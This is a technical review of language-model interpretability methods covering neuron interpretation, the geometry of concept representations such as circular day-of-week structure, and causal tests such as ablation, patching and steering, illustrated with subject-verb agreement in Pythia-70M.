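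The difference between neurons and learned features looks smaller still in transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found many transcoder features that each largely duplicate a single neuron, with matching input and output directions and matching activity.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what the neuron contributes. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the J-lens to find words that a model is disposed to output, now or later.

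The idea is to nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ and see how the final layer shifts, both at that token and at all later ones. For small nudges the shift is linear, so a matrix describes it. Averaging this matrix over token positions and 1,000 varied prompts gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying w by J_ℓ estimates what the neuron's output becomes by the end of the network. The dot product of the result with each vocabulary vector gives that token's score, and the highest-scoring tokens describe the neuron's output.

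For example, a model might have activations of two numbers, which its later layers swap. If the vocabulary vectors are (0, 1) for "are" and (0, −1) for "is", then comparing a neuron's w = (2, 0) directly with the vocabulary gives 0 for both words. The J-lens first swaps the numbers in w to get (0, 2), which scores 2 for "are" and −2 for "is". The neuron's positive pole therefore promotes the plural verb, and its negative pole promotes the singular.

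With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Facts were distributed across neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism was still readable.

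The 1 percent is a share of sampled cases, so it can't be converted into a share of neurons with one meaning. The figure also depends on the lens, which can detect only concepts that correspond to single tokens and gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and learns how to weight them, mostly by discarding the bad clusters.

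Grammatical number is hard to study with any such lens. A neuron that helps predict a plural verb should promote "are", "were" and "have", which is easy to recognise. But a neuron that marks the noun "keys" as plural may produce a signal that only an attention head uses, several words later. The neuron's average effect on any one word across 1,000 mostly irrelevant prompts could then be too small to see.

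### How many neurons have one job?

The most widely quoted figures in this debate come from Cammarata's October 2026 essay. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. He estimated that another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and that about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

As Cammarata himself says, these shares depend on the cut-off below which the audit ignores activations, and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other topics, including other voyages and steam engines. An auditor could call this one job with offshoots or several jobs. A higher cut-off would exclude the weaker activations, so the neuron would appear to have only one job. Similarly, an auditor could say that a neuron that fires on "keys", "they" and "are"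 has one job, detecting plurals, or three, one for each part of speech.

The results also depend on the tools. Cammarata's tool looked only at the preceding text, and it reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. He treats the 90 percent as a rough indication and thinks it more important to ask why things share a neuron, which he mostly attributes to the way neurons grow during training. That is reasonable, but it makes the 90 percent a weak measurement. The figure is useful mainly in contrast with the 1.7 percent from 2023, and even that comparison mixes different models, tools and standards.

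Cammarata and four colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed the essay with a more testable study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9 percent.

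They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and gave these to a judge model, which could tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is lenient, since a description of the right general topic would often be enough. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced it with activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. This reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage, though only where the neuron was firing strongly. Most neurons had a single mode (one kind of computational role) or one mode that mattered far more than the others.

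The sparsity figure has drawn the sharpest criticism. Besides the experts chosen by the router, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that counting this expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. The higher figure may be somewhat too high, because it counts all of the shared expert's neurons as kept (about 500, as the percentages imply), and many of them may be dispensable. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 percent was enough to hold the loss within the same limit. The model is still sparse by that count, but the share it needs is about one and a half times the original figure. Across other models, larger ones need more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total.

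The router may also make expert neurons look more selective, because each neuron only receives the tokens that the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It is unknown whether this applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

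Another objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that the results could look different on unusual input, such as gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. An average loss can hide such cases because rare kinds of text contribute little to it. This is a gap in the evidence, but nobody has shown that neurons become harder to read on such text.

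### Neurons as detectors

If neurons have functions that can be described, they should be able to detect concepts without labelled data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this on harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

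Autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons when compared with ordinary probes. A probe is still the better detector for singular and plural nouns, which are easy to label. Neurons are useful for finding which parts of the network produce the distinction that the probe detects.

### Finding the neurons for grammatical number

Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons, 2,048 in each layer. They are ungated, and their activation function shrinks negative values toward zero, so only the positive pole fires strongly. In a gated model, each step applies to both poles separately.

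1. Pair every training sentence with its partner, such as "Today the key near the table" and "Today the keys near the table". Record each neuron's activation after the nonlinear function, at the subject and at the last token.
2. Score each neuron with RelP, using the model's preference for plural over singular verbs as m, and average over all pairs.
3. On the development nouns, keep the k highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their averages over equally many singular and plural sentences. Increase k until faithfulness reaches a level chosen in advance, such as 0.9. Then average those k neurons instead and check that agreement fails.
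4. For each neuron that remains, collect passages across its whole range of activation and read its output vector with the J-lens.
5. Use the description to predict the neuron's activity on the test nouns, on irregular plurals such as "men", on singulars such as "bus", and in ordinary text from other subject areas.

The score in step 2 matters because a neuron can respond strongly to grammatical number while having little effect on the verb. Suppose one neuron goes from 0.2 on "key" to 2.2 on "keys", and each unit of activation shifts the preference towards the plural by 0.15. Its score is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. Another goes from 0.1 to 5.1, but each unit shifts the preference by only 0.01, so it scores 0.05. Ranking by response alone would rank the second neuron higher.

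Step 4 works better if the passages are sorted into groups before anyone describes them. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's meanings in this way and revises each description according to how well it predicts the activations. In three open models, its descriptions matched the neurons' activity more closely than those written in a single pass. Step 5 uses ordinary text to check whether the neuron has a second function that would not show up in agreement sentences.

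### When to use learned features instead

Neurons are a good starting point for studying how an MLP computes something. Reading them requires no additional training, leaves no reconstruction error, and doesn't depend on an autoencoder's dictionary size or random initialization. A model's checkpoints also share the same set of neurons, though a neuron's function may change between checkpoints.

Learned features are preferable to neurons for studying information that MLP neurons don't produce. For example, the embedding of "keys" may already contain a plural direction, and attention may copy it to the verb without involving any neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, so describing its contents requires a probe, a dictionary or a lens. Features also help when a concept is spread over neurons that are hard to interpret individually. *Darkness Visible* (2026) assigns roles to 27 neurons,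 classes about 3,040 others as entangled, and recommends sparse autoencoders for those.

Even when neurons are readable individually, there can be too many to interpret together. When Arora and colleagues traced how a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They consider circuits of this size hard for a person to interpret, and report that their later automated pipeline does much of the grouping and describing. If 200 neurons represent grammatical number but all write along nearly the same direction, that direction is a shorter description than a list of the neurons.

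## Working out the shape of a representation

One direction can be enough to represent grammatical number, but a model could arrange the seven days of the week along a line, around a circle or in seven unrelated places. The distances between the days' activations differ in each case, so measuring them can show which arrangement the model has learned.

### Averages, components and distances

We start by collecting activations for each value at one layer and token position, using the same sentence templates for every value. We then average each value's activations to get its centroid.

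We then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the centroids, which subtracts their mean and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components gives a rough picture but omits the others, so we also measure the distances between centroids in the full space and compare them with the distances we would expect for each candidate shape.

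On a circle of radius 1, the distance between two days that are k steps apart by the shorter route is

2 sin(180° × k / 7)

| Day | Position on the circle | Distance from Monday: circle | Line | Separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.56 | 2 | 1 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.95 | 3 | 1 |
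| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.95 | 4 | 1 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 1.56 | 5 | 1 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.87 | 6 | 1 |

Sunday is the most useful day for telling a circle from a line. On a circle, Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, but on a line running from Monday to Sunday, it is six times as far away. Evenly spaced days on a line vary along only one principal component, while days evenly spaced around a circle vary equally along two, and seven equidistant clusters vary equally along six.

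Real centroids are messier because a model may also separate the weekend from working days, or common words from rare ones, and these differences add components. Chris Olah of Anthropic warns in an informal note from July 2024 that the later components may be essential to getting the distances right, so a clean picture in the first two components doesn't show that the rest are noise.

A plot can also show the days in the correct order by chance. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring direction and starting point, so unrelated centroids would show the correct order on one plot in 360. But Pythia-70M has six layers, and the six components of seven centroids form 15 pairs in each layer, for 90 plots in total. If the plots are independent, someone who looks at all of them has about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one correct ring even when the centroids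 are unrelated.

The leave-one-day-out test from the running example guards against this. If Monday is at 0 degrees, regressions trained without Wednesday should place it near 103 degrees. Random guesses are wrong by 90 degrees on average.

Even a correct ring may be seven separate points rather than a continuous curve. Olah suggests checking where the model represents a time between two days. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of continuity. Olah also argues that a circle need not contradict the linear representation hypothesis. In Olah's view, the more important part of the hypothesis is that the vectors of different features add together and that a stronger feature has a longer vector. A feature with several dimensions can satisfy both.

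### Tidy averages, untidy tokens

Centroids, the averages of the tokens for each value, can form an orderly curve even when single tokens don't. Suppose neighbouring centroids are 1 unit apart and single tokens scatter around them with a standard deviation of 3. An average of 100 tokens is typically off by only about 0.3, so two neighbouring centroids come out in the right order 99 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for two single tokens. The tokens for one value may also form two clumps, with the centroid in the empty space between them. Plotting single held-out tokens along with the centroids helps reveal both problems.

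Bassi and Tomar (2026) give this warning about their own results in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They computed centroids for several ordered values in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, and counted the components needed to capture 90 percent of the centroids' variance.

| Value | Components needed | Best probe score on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table (0–8) | 1 | 98 to 99.6% correct |
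| Depth of nested brackets (0–10) | 1 | 53 to 57% correct |
| Indentation of code (0–5) | 2 or 3, but 1 in some layers of Qwen3-4B | 94 to 95% correct |
| Row in a table (0–14) | 1 to 4 | 75 to 82% correct |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten (0–8) | 4 or 5 | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 |

The single component in the bracket result may reflect one outlier. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the centroid for depth 0 pointed in a different direction from the others, and those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. An outlier can produce a dominant component even when the other centroids have no order. For example, if ten centroids each lie 1 unit from their common centre in unrelated directions and an eleventh lies 10 units away, the first component captures about 90 percent of the variance. Repeating the analysis without the most extreme value is a useful check.

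Bassi and Tomar tentatively suggest that a value needs only one dimension when the token itself reveals it, and more when the model must combine information from several positions or work out a meaning. This fits brackets poorly, since an opening bracket can occur at any depth.

In a more convincing test, they replaced a token's position along the top three centroid directions with that of a token with a different value. Probe accuracy on the four structural values fell by 26 to 83 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for three random directions. The information is therefore concentrated in those few directions, whether or not the tokens lie near a curve.

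### Scoring rival shapes

Researchers can also define several shapes in advance and score them. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, define a shape by the ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two labels. For dates on a circle, this is the same kind of distance as in the table of days. Their method then looks for a matrix W that projects the activations x into three dimensions and minimises

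Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. Solving this directly is expensive, so in practice the method constructs points with the ideal distances and fits W to them by ridge regression. For a circle, that is nearly the same as predicting the sine and cosine.

The score for each shape is its stress on held-out activations:

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance. A perfect fit has a stress of 0, and a projection that puts every activation at the same point has a stress of 1.

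Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fitted the models' representations. Their prompts described three people ("Anna took a bus on the 16th of January") and ended in an unfinished answer ("The first person that took a bus was"). At the last token, a circle fitted dates best, a semicircle fitted the years of historical events best, and a line with logarithmic spacing fitted durations best. With few exceptions, the best shape was the same in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The logarithmic spacing may be an artefact, because the durations in the prompts were spaced that way.

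The margins were often small. For dates in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the circle scored 2.21 on the scale −log S (higher is better), the semicircle 2.04, the line 1.73 and separate clusters 0.46. With ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, the best shape for most tasks was not significantly better than the next two or three. When Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times, the best shape was significantly better than the rest in nearly every task. But these resamples reuse the same 500 or so activations, and Hai and Li's simulations showed how easily repeated splits of one dataset produce false significance when treated as independent. The agreement between model families is therefore better evidence for the shapes than the significance tests are.

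The method also needs more than two groups. When dates were split into warm and cold months, every shape that separated the two groups got exactly the same score. The same would happen with singular and plural, so an ordinary probe is the right tool for that distinction.

### A map of the night sky

A spherical representation needs three dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for one in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and took the top eight principal components at the last token. They then predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere from these components, using a linear regression fitted to the other 187 objects.

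At best, the regression explained 65 to 85 percent of the variance in six of the models, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, even though it gave the coordinates of over 70 percent of objects to within 1 degree when asked directly.

The obvious alternative to a sphere is a flat chart of the two celestial coordinates. On such a chart, right ascension (the equivalent of longitude) jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so neighbouring points on either side of the jump are far apart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the distances between activations as a weighted sum of distances along each coordinate of the sphere and the chart. Right ascension had a weight of zero or less, which rules out the flat chart in those eight components.

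The map depends heavily on the prompts. With generic ones such as "the age of X is estimated to be", it did not appear in the top eight components. The final prompts were the kind that had worked best in earlier trials, so the scores are probably somewhat high. Another problem is that the answer to these prompts is a neighbour. Orion stays in the training data when Betelgeuse is left out, and the activation at the last token may already encode "Orion" as the coming answer. Holding out a whole region of the sky would be a stricter test.

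Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe their sphere as the first known curved representation that has more than one dimension and does not separate into one-dimensional parts. But Tiblias and colleagues had already found that, in three small models, a sphere fitted the locations of cities better than the other shapes they tested.

### Hierarchies

Some concepts form trees. For example, Japan belongs to Eastern Asia, which belongs to Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each level of each tree, they approximated the model's step from a child ("Osaka") to its parent ("Japan") with a linear map. Running the map backwards from a parent's activation gives a direction that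 the parent's children should share. To predict a new child's parent, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation.

The maps were trained on some branches, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested on others, such as Asia and Africa. On items that all four models could answer, the method identified the right parent 53 to 98 percent of the time and did worst on research topics.

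Performance peaked when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, a small share of the 3,000 to 5,000 in the models' activations. The scores were averaged over all five trees, which range from about 30 parents (organisations) to about 290 (places), so the peak is weak evidence of how many dimensions any one hierarchy needs.

The dimensions mostly differed from tree to tree, but the arrangement within them looked similar, with branches forming clusters and levels separating within each branch. Sakata and colleagues compared the arrangements using persistent homology, which records the clusters and loops that appear as points are joined over growing distances. On this measure, the trees differed from one another by 0.3 to 2.5 and from ordinary nouns by about 4.3. The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding the trees alike, because their points had all gone through the linear maps and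 averaging, while the nouns were raw activations.

### Half-spaces and regions

Another account of hierarchy starts from attributes. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that each attribute m has a direction d and a threshold τ, and that an object with activation v has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ

This condition cuts the space in two, and a concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. For example, "children" would lie in both the plural half and the human half. The region for human plurals is the overlap of these halves, so it lies inside the region for plurals. An ordering of concepts by containment is a lattice if any two concepts have a largest common subconcept and a smallest common superconcept.

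Xiong tested this on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using attributes that GPT-4o had assigned. Learned directions recovered the attributes with F1 scores of 70 to 83 percent, compared with 45 to 50 percent for random directions. Predictions of whether one concept includes another scored 57 to 77 percent. As model size increased from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the scores for events and cognition rose much more than those for animals, plants and foods.

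These results support the half-spaces better than the lattice. Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even a table filled in at random, so we can't learn anything about the model from the lattice's existence. The examples of overlap are also weak. The top terms for the overlap of "dog" and "wolf" include "puppy", "beagle" and "spaniel", none of which are wolves. These terms look more like the results of a search for similar words.

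Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, make no assumption about attributes and need no labels. They use a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions and describes an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are a few local directions (ten in this study), and z gives the activation's position along them. A circle of days would appear as several neighbouring regions, each covering an arc, with a local direction running along it.

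They trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered a broad theme such as films, with local directions for fantasy, television and crime. Others covered one word, such as "National", in different contexts. Broad concepts often spanned several regions. In the versions with 8,000 regions, 61 percent of sampled regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

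Shafran and colleagues rated 96 percent of this decomposition as interpretable, weighted by size, compared with 29 percent for sparse autoencoders, but the two figures come from different tests. People judged whether nearby activations in a region shared a concept, while a language model judged whether existing descriptions of autoencoder features fitted the text. Researchers choose the number of regions, just as they choose the size of a dictionary, and more regions meant narrower ones, especially in Gemma.

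### How context changes the shape

In Tiblias and colleagues' experiments, the same dates formed a circle when the question was who did something first and clusters when it was who did it in spring. These shapes appeared in the activations at the last token. The question came after the dates, so it could not have changed the activations at the dates. Anyone claiming that dates form a circle should therefore specify the token and the task.

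Context can also change the activation of the word itself. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured this in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The study placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: w.") and in five others, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by w." A word's displacement is its activation in one of the five sentences minus its activation in the neutral one.

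The same context moved different words differently. The displacements varied in many directions, and the first principal component captured only 7 to 15 percent of their variance. In the four models reported in detail, more concrete words tended to deviate less from the average direction (rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (−0.22 to −0.32). Hu and colleagues also found that the pattern of displacements in one model helps predict the pattern in another.

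But the words share much of their movement. The average squared angle between a displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. PCA subtracts the average displacement before finding components, so the first component's low share describes only the variation that remains after the common shift is removed. A single vector per context is therefore a fair approximation, but it misses a good deal about each word.

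An activation can also move as evidence accumulates. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. They call this the model's belief about the mean and spread. When they varied the true mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve, and varying the spread produced another.

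They then switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. The activation left the curve of constant spread, passed through states of high uncertainty and rejoined the curve at the other end.

Because the path bends, no single direction measures the mean everywhere. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but did worse on pairs further away. A set of probes, one for each mean, reached 99 percent accuracy in the last layer. The bend also means that moving an activation in a straight line between two points on the curve takes it off the curve. For example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday on the circle is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre, where there are no days.

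### What would count as the shape expanding

A more capable model can represent a concept with the same shape as a less capable one. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, for example, all represent dates as a circle. If the shape expands, it can do so in at least three ways, and each needs its own measurement.

A representation may gain dimensions during training. An early checkpoint might use one component to separate the weekend from working days, while a later one uses two to represent the full circle of days. A new component should count only if it improves predictions on held-out data. Bassi and Tomar's table rows needed one component in some layers of Qwen3-4B and three or four in the Gemma models, with similar probe accuracy, so having more components does not by itself mean a better representation. Noise in the centroids also adds components, so each checkpoint needs the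 same number of tokens per value.

The spacing may become finer, so that the model separates neighbouring values more clearly. We can measure this by dividing the distance between two centroids by the standard deviation of single-token activations along the line between them. The division is needed because activations can grow during training, which increases the distance even if the values are no easier to tell apart. Suppose the centroids for Monday and Tuesday go from 2 units apart to 4. If the standard deviation stays at 2, the separation has doubled, but if it also grows from 2 to 4, the separation is unchanged.

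A value may also branch into several during training. For plurals, we can compute the average difference between plural and singular separately for nouns that name people and nouns that name objects, using the same templates at every checkpoint. At first, the two differences might be as similar as those from two random halves of the nouns. If they later diverge by more than random halves do, and the divergence recurs on new nouns, the plural has branched. With the region model, we have to keep the number of regions fixed across checkpoints, as we do with dictionary size for sparse autoencoders.

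## Testing whether the model uses the representation

A probe can decode information that no later layer uses, and later layers may also not use a neat curve through centroids. Researchers test for use by changing an activation while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. They can remove a direction (ablation), swap activations between two inputs (patching), learn which subspace to swap (distributed alignment search) or push the activation along a direction (steering).

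### The indirect effect

Every intervention needs a score for the output. For "The key next to the cabinets", a convenient score is

m = ln P(are) − ln P(is)

which is negative when the model prefers the right verb. The indirect effect of a component is the change in this score when we alter the component and leave the input alone:

indirect effect = m(component altered) − m(component unaltered)

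Schiffman gives the probabilities for this prompt before and after flipping the number axis, which means moving the activation to the same distance on the other side of the average.

| | P(is) | P(are) | ln P(is) | ln P(are) | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.51 | 0.06 | −0.67 | −2.81 | −2.14 |
| After | 0.01 | 0.75 | −4.61 | −0.29 | 4.32 |

The indirect effect is 4.32 − (−2.14) = 6.46, so the odds of "are" against "is" rose about 640-fold. Because the 0.01 is rounded, the true effect could be from about 6 to a little over 7. Bayazit and colleagues use the same kind of score for features they set to zero, then compare a feature's effects between checkpoints.

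### Removing a direction

If v is a direction of length one and μ is the average activation, ablation replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v)v

This moves the activation to the average position along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Some studies set the position to zero instead, which can have a different effect. Suppose singular nouns sit at 0 along v and plural nouns at 4. Setting every noun to 0 makes them all singular, while setting them to 2 favours neither singular nor plural. Pythia-70M may well work like this, since it seems to represent the singular largely as the absence of a plural marker.

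Schiffman scored agreement by AUC, the probability that the model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural prompt than after a singular one. Removing the number axis lowered the AUC to 0.25 or less in all six models, while keeping only that axis left it at 0.91 or more. Erasing number should only lower the AUC to 0.5, so something left in the activation must make the model favour the wrong verb, perhaps the number of the second noun ("cabinets").

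If removing a representation ruins the behaviour, the behaviour depended on something that the removal destroyed. If the behaviour survives, another copy of the information may have compensated. Schiffman found such a case with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token controlled the answer, and flipping it made the models choose the wrong name. But removing it left the AUC at 0.80 or more. The AUC fell towards chance (0.53 to 0.69) only when Schiffman removed larger subspaces at both the last token and the repeated name.

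*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found that BERT's encoding of the subject's grammatical number spreads to other tokens in the middle layers when another word, such as an embedded verb, also reveals that number. Ablating the encoding only at the subject would leave the copies on other tokens in place.

### Swapping activations between paired inputs

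Patching works on minimal pairs:

1. Run the model on "Today the keys near the table" and save the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run it on "Today the key near the table", and replace the activation at the same layer and token with the saved one.
3. Compute the indirect effect on the verb.
4. Repeat for every layer and token, and in the opposite direction.

In early layers, a swap at the subject should change the verb. Once attention has copied the subject's number to the last token, a swap at the last token should have a large effect and a swap at the subject should have little. The results therefore show where the information travels. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found that, in Spanish sentences, attention moved information from the subject to the last token at layer 13 of Gemma 2B.

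A successful swap shows that the difference between the two activations is enough to change the verb. But the swap carries over everything that differs, including the identity of the word "keys". In a narrower version, Solinsky and Pakhomov set just one feature, a plural feature on the subject, to its value in the partner sentence. Lowering the feature on plural nouns worked better than raising it on singular ones.

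Researchers often rank features by gradients, as RelP does for neurons, to avoid swapping thousands of them one at a time. Gradients describe only the response to a tiny change, so they can miss important features. A gradient search by Solinsky and Pakhomov found three plural features in the first MLP when the noun was the main subject, but only one of them when the noun was the subject of an embedded clause, as in "The man that the dog". Full-sized changes showed that the other two also strongly affected the verb in the embedded clause.

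### Learning which subspace to swap

Distributed alignment search learns the direction to swap, so it doesn't depend on a probe or a dictionary. For one direction v, it combines a base activation and a source activation:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v)v

The base and source nouns can be different. For example, if the base is "key", the source is "dogs", and v carries number, the model should continue "key" with "are" after the swap. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v so that these swaps produce the intended verb as often as possible. v is then tested on new nouns. A concept like the days of the week would need several directions.

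The learned direction may not be the one along which nouns differ from their plurals. In the small example used for probes, "key" was at (0, 0), "dog" at (2, 2) and "bird" at (4, 4), and each plural was 2 higher in the second number. Suppose the later layers produce a plural verb when y − x − 1 is positive, and take "bird" as the base and "keys", at (0, 2), as the source. Swapping along (0, 1) gives (4, 2), which scores −3, so the verb stays singular. Swapping along (−1, 1), scaled to length one, gives (3, 5), which scores +1 and makes the verb plural. Training would therefore settle on (−1, 1). However, no noun in the example has the activation (3, 5), so the swap succeeds by creating a state that the model never produced by itself.

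Distributed alignment search performed well in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks. Because the method trains on the desired output, it may succeed by finding a direction that can force that output whether or not the model uses the direction. *CausalGym* therefore adapts control tasks, which probing studies use to measure selectivity. In the noun experiment, we could train a second search whose swaps must produce two arbitrary words in place of "is" and "are". If that works nearly as well, we learn little about number from the first result.

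### Steering

Steering adds a vector d, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

A successful intervention shows that the change is sufficient for the effect. The effect can extend beyond the examples used to find the direction. Schiffman chose the number axis using only forms of "be", but when steered along it, Llama-3.1-8B also wrote "artificial intelligence have". In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, adding a direction found in English sentences changed Spanish verb predictions from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. This is good evidence that the direction's effect isn't limited to the language used to find it.

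A direction can steer an output even if the model doesn't normally use it to produce that output. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M's fifth MLP that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it on the last token of prompts like "The dog that the cat sees". But in unaltered runs, the feature's value there depended on whether "cat", not "dog", was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the next verb agree with "dog". Solinsky and Pakhomov now also check that a feature takes clearly different values on singular and plural inputs in unaltered runs.

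A concept can be present in a model even when steering fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 concepts with two values each. Some were present in the activations, but their difference-of-means vectors were not aligned with the model's output vocabulary, and steering had no effect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* points out that the same steering method may work on one input and fail on another, so a result should include the spread across prompts as well as the average.

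### Why several directions can do the same job

In the noun example, the later layers respond only to y − x. Adding (0, 2), (−2, 0) or (−1, 1) to "key" raises y − x by 2, so each of these vectors makes the verb plural, even though the first two are perpendicular. Adding (2, 2) has no effect because it leaves y − x unchanged.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. If a small push along some direction leaves the output unchanged, adding that direction to any steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. They also compared two ways of finding vectors for traits such as politeness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.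 This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that each do very little will also have similar effects. The argument is exact only for small pushes, and a direction with no effect on one prompt may matter on another.

The shape of activation space gives a further reason, which also applies to probes. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, treat a model's natural activations as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. At each point, some directions run along the surface (the tangent space) and the rest leave it (the normal space). They prove that a network's response to activations pushed off the surface can change while its response to activations on the surface stays the same. Ordinary inputs therefore cannot fully determine how the network will respond to such a push.

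If our noun activations had a third number, z, that was always 0, probe weights of (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 5) would give identical scores on every real noun. They could behave very differently as steering vectors, because the second would push z to values that never occur in real text. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise warns that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, which researchers tend to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

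A trained network's off-surface response still contains useful information. The J-lens estimates how a change in an activation affects later output. When Mackey and colleagues removed the part of the J-lens normal to the surface, its readings generally became much worse. They attribute the useful off-surface information to how training shapes the network.

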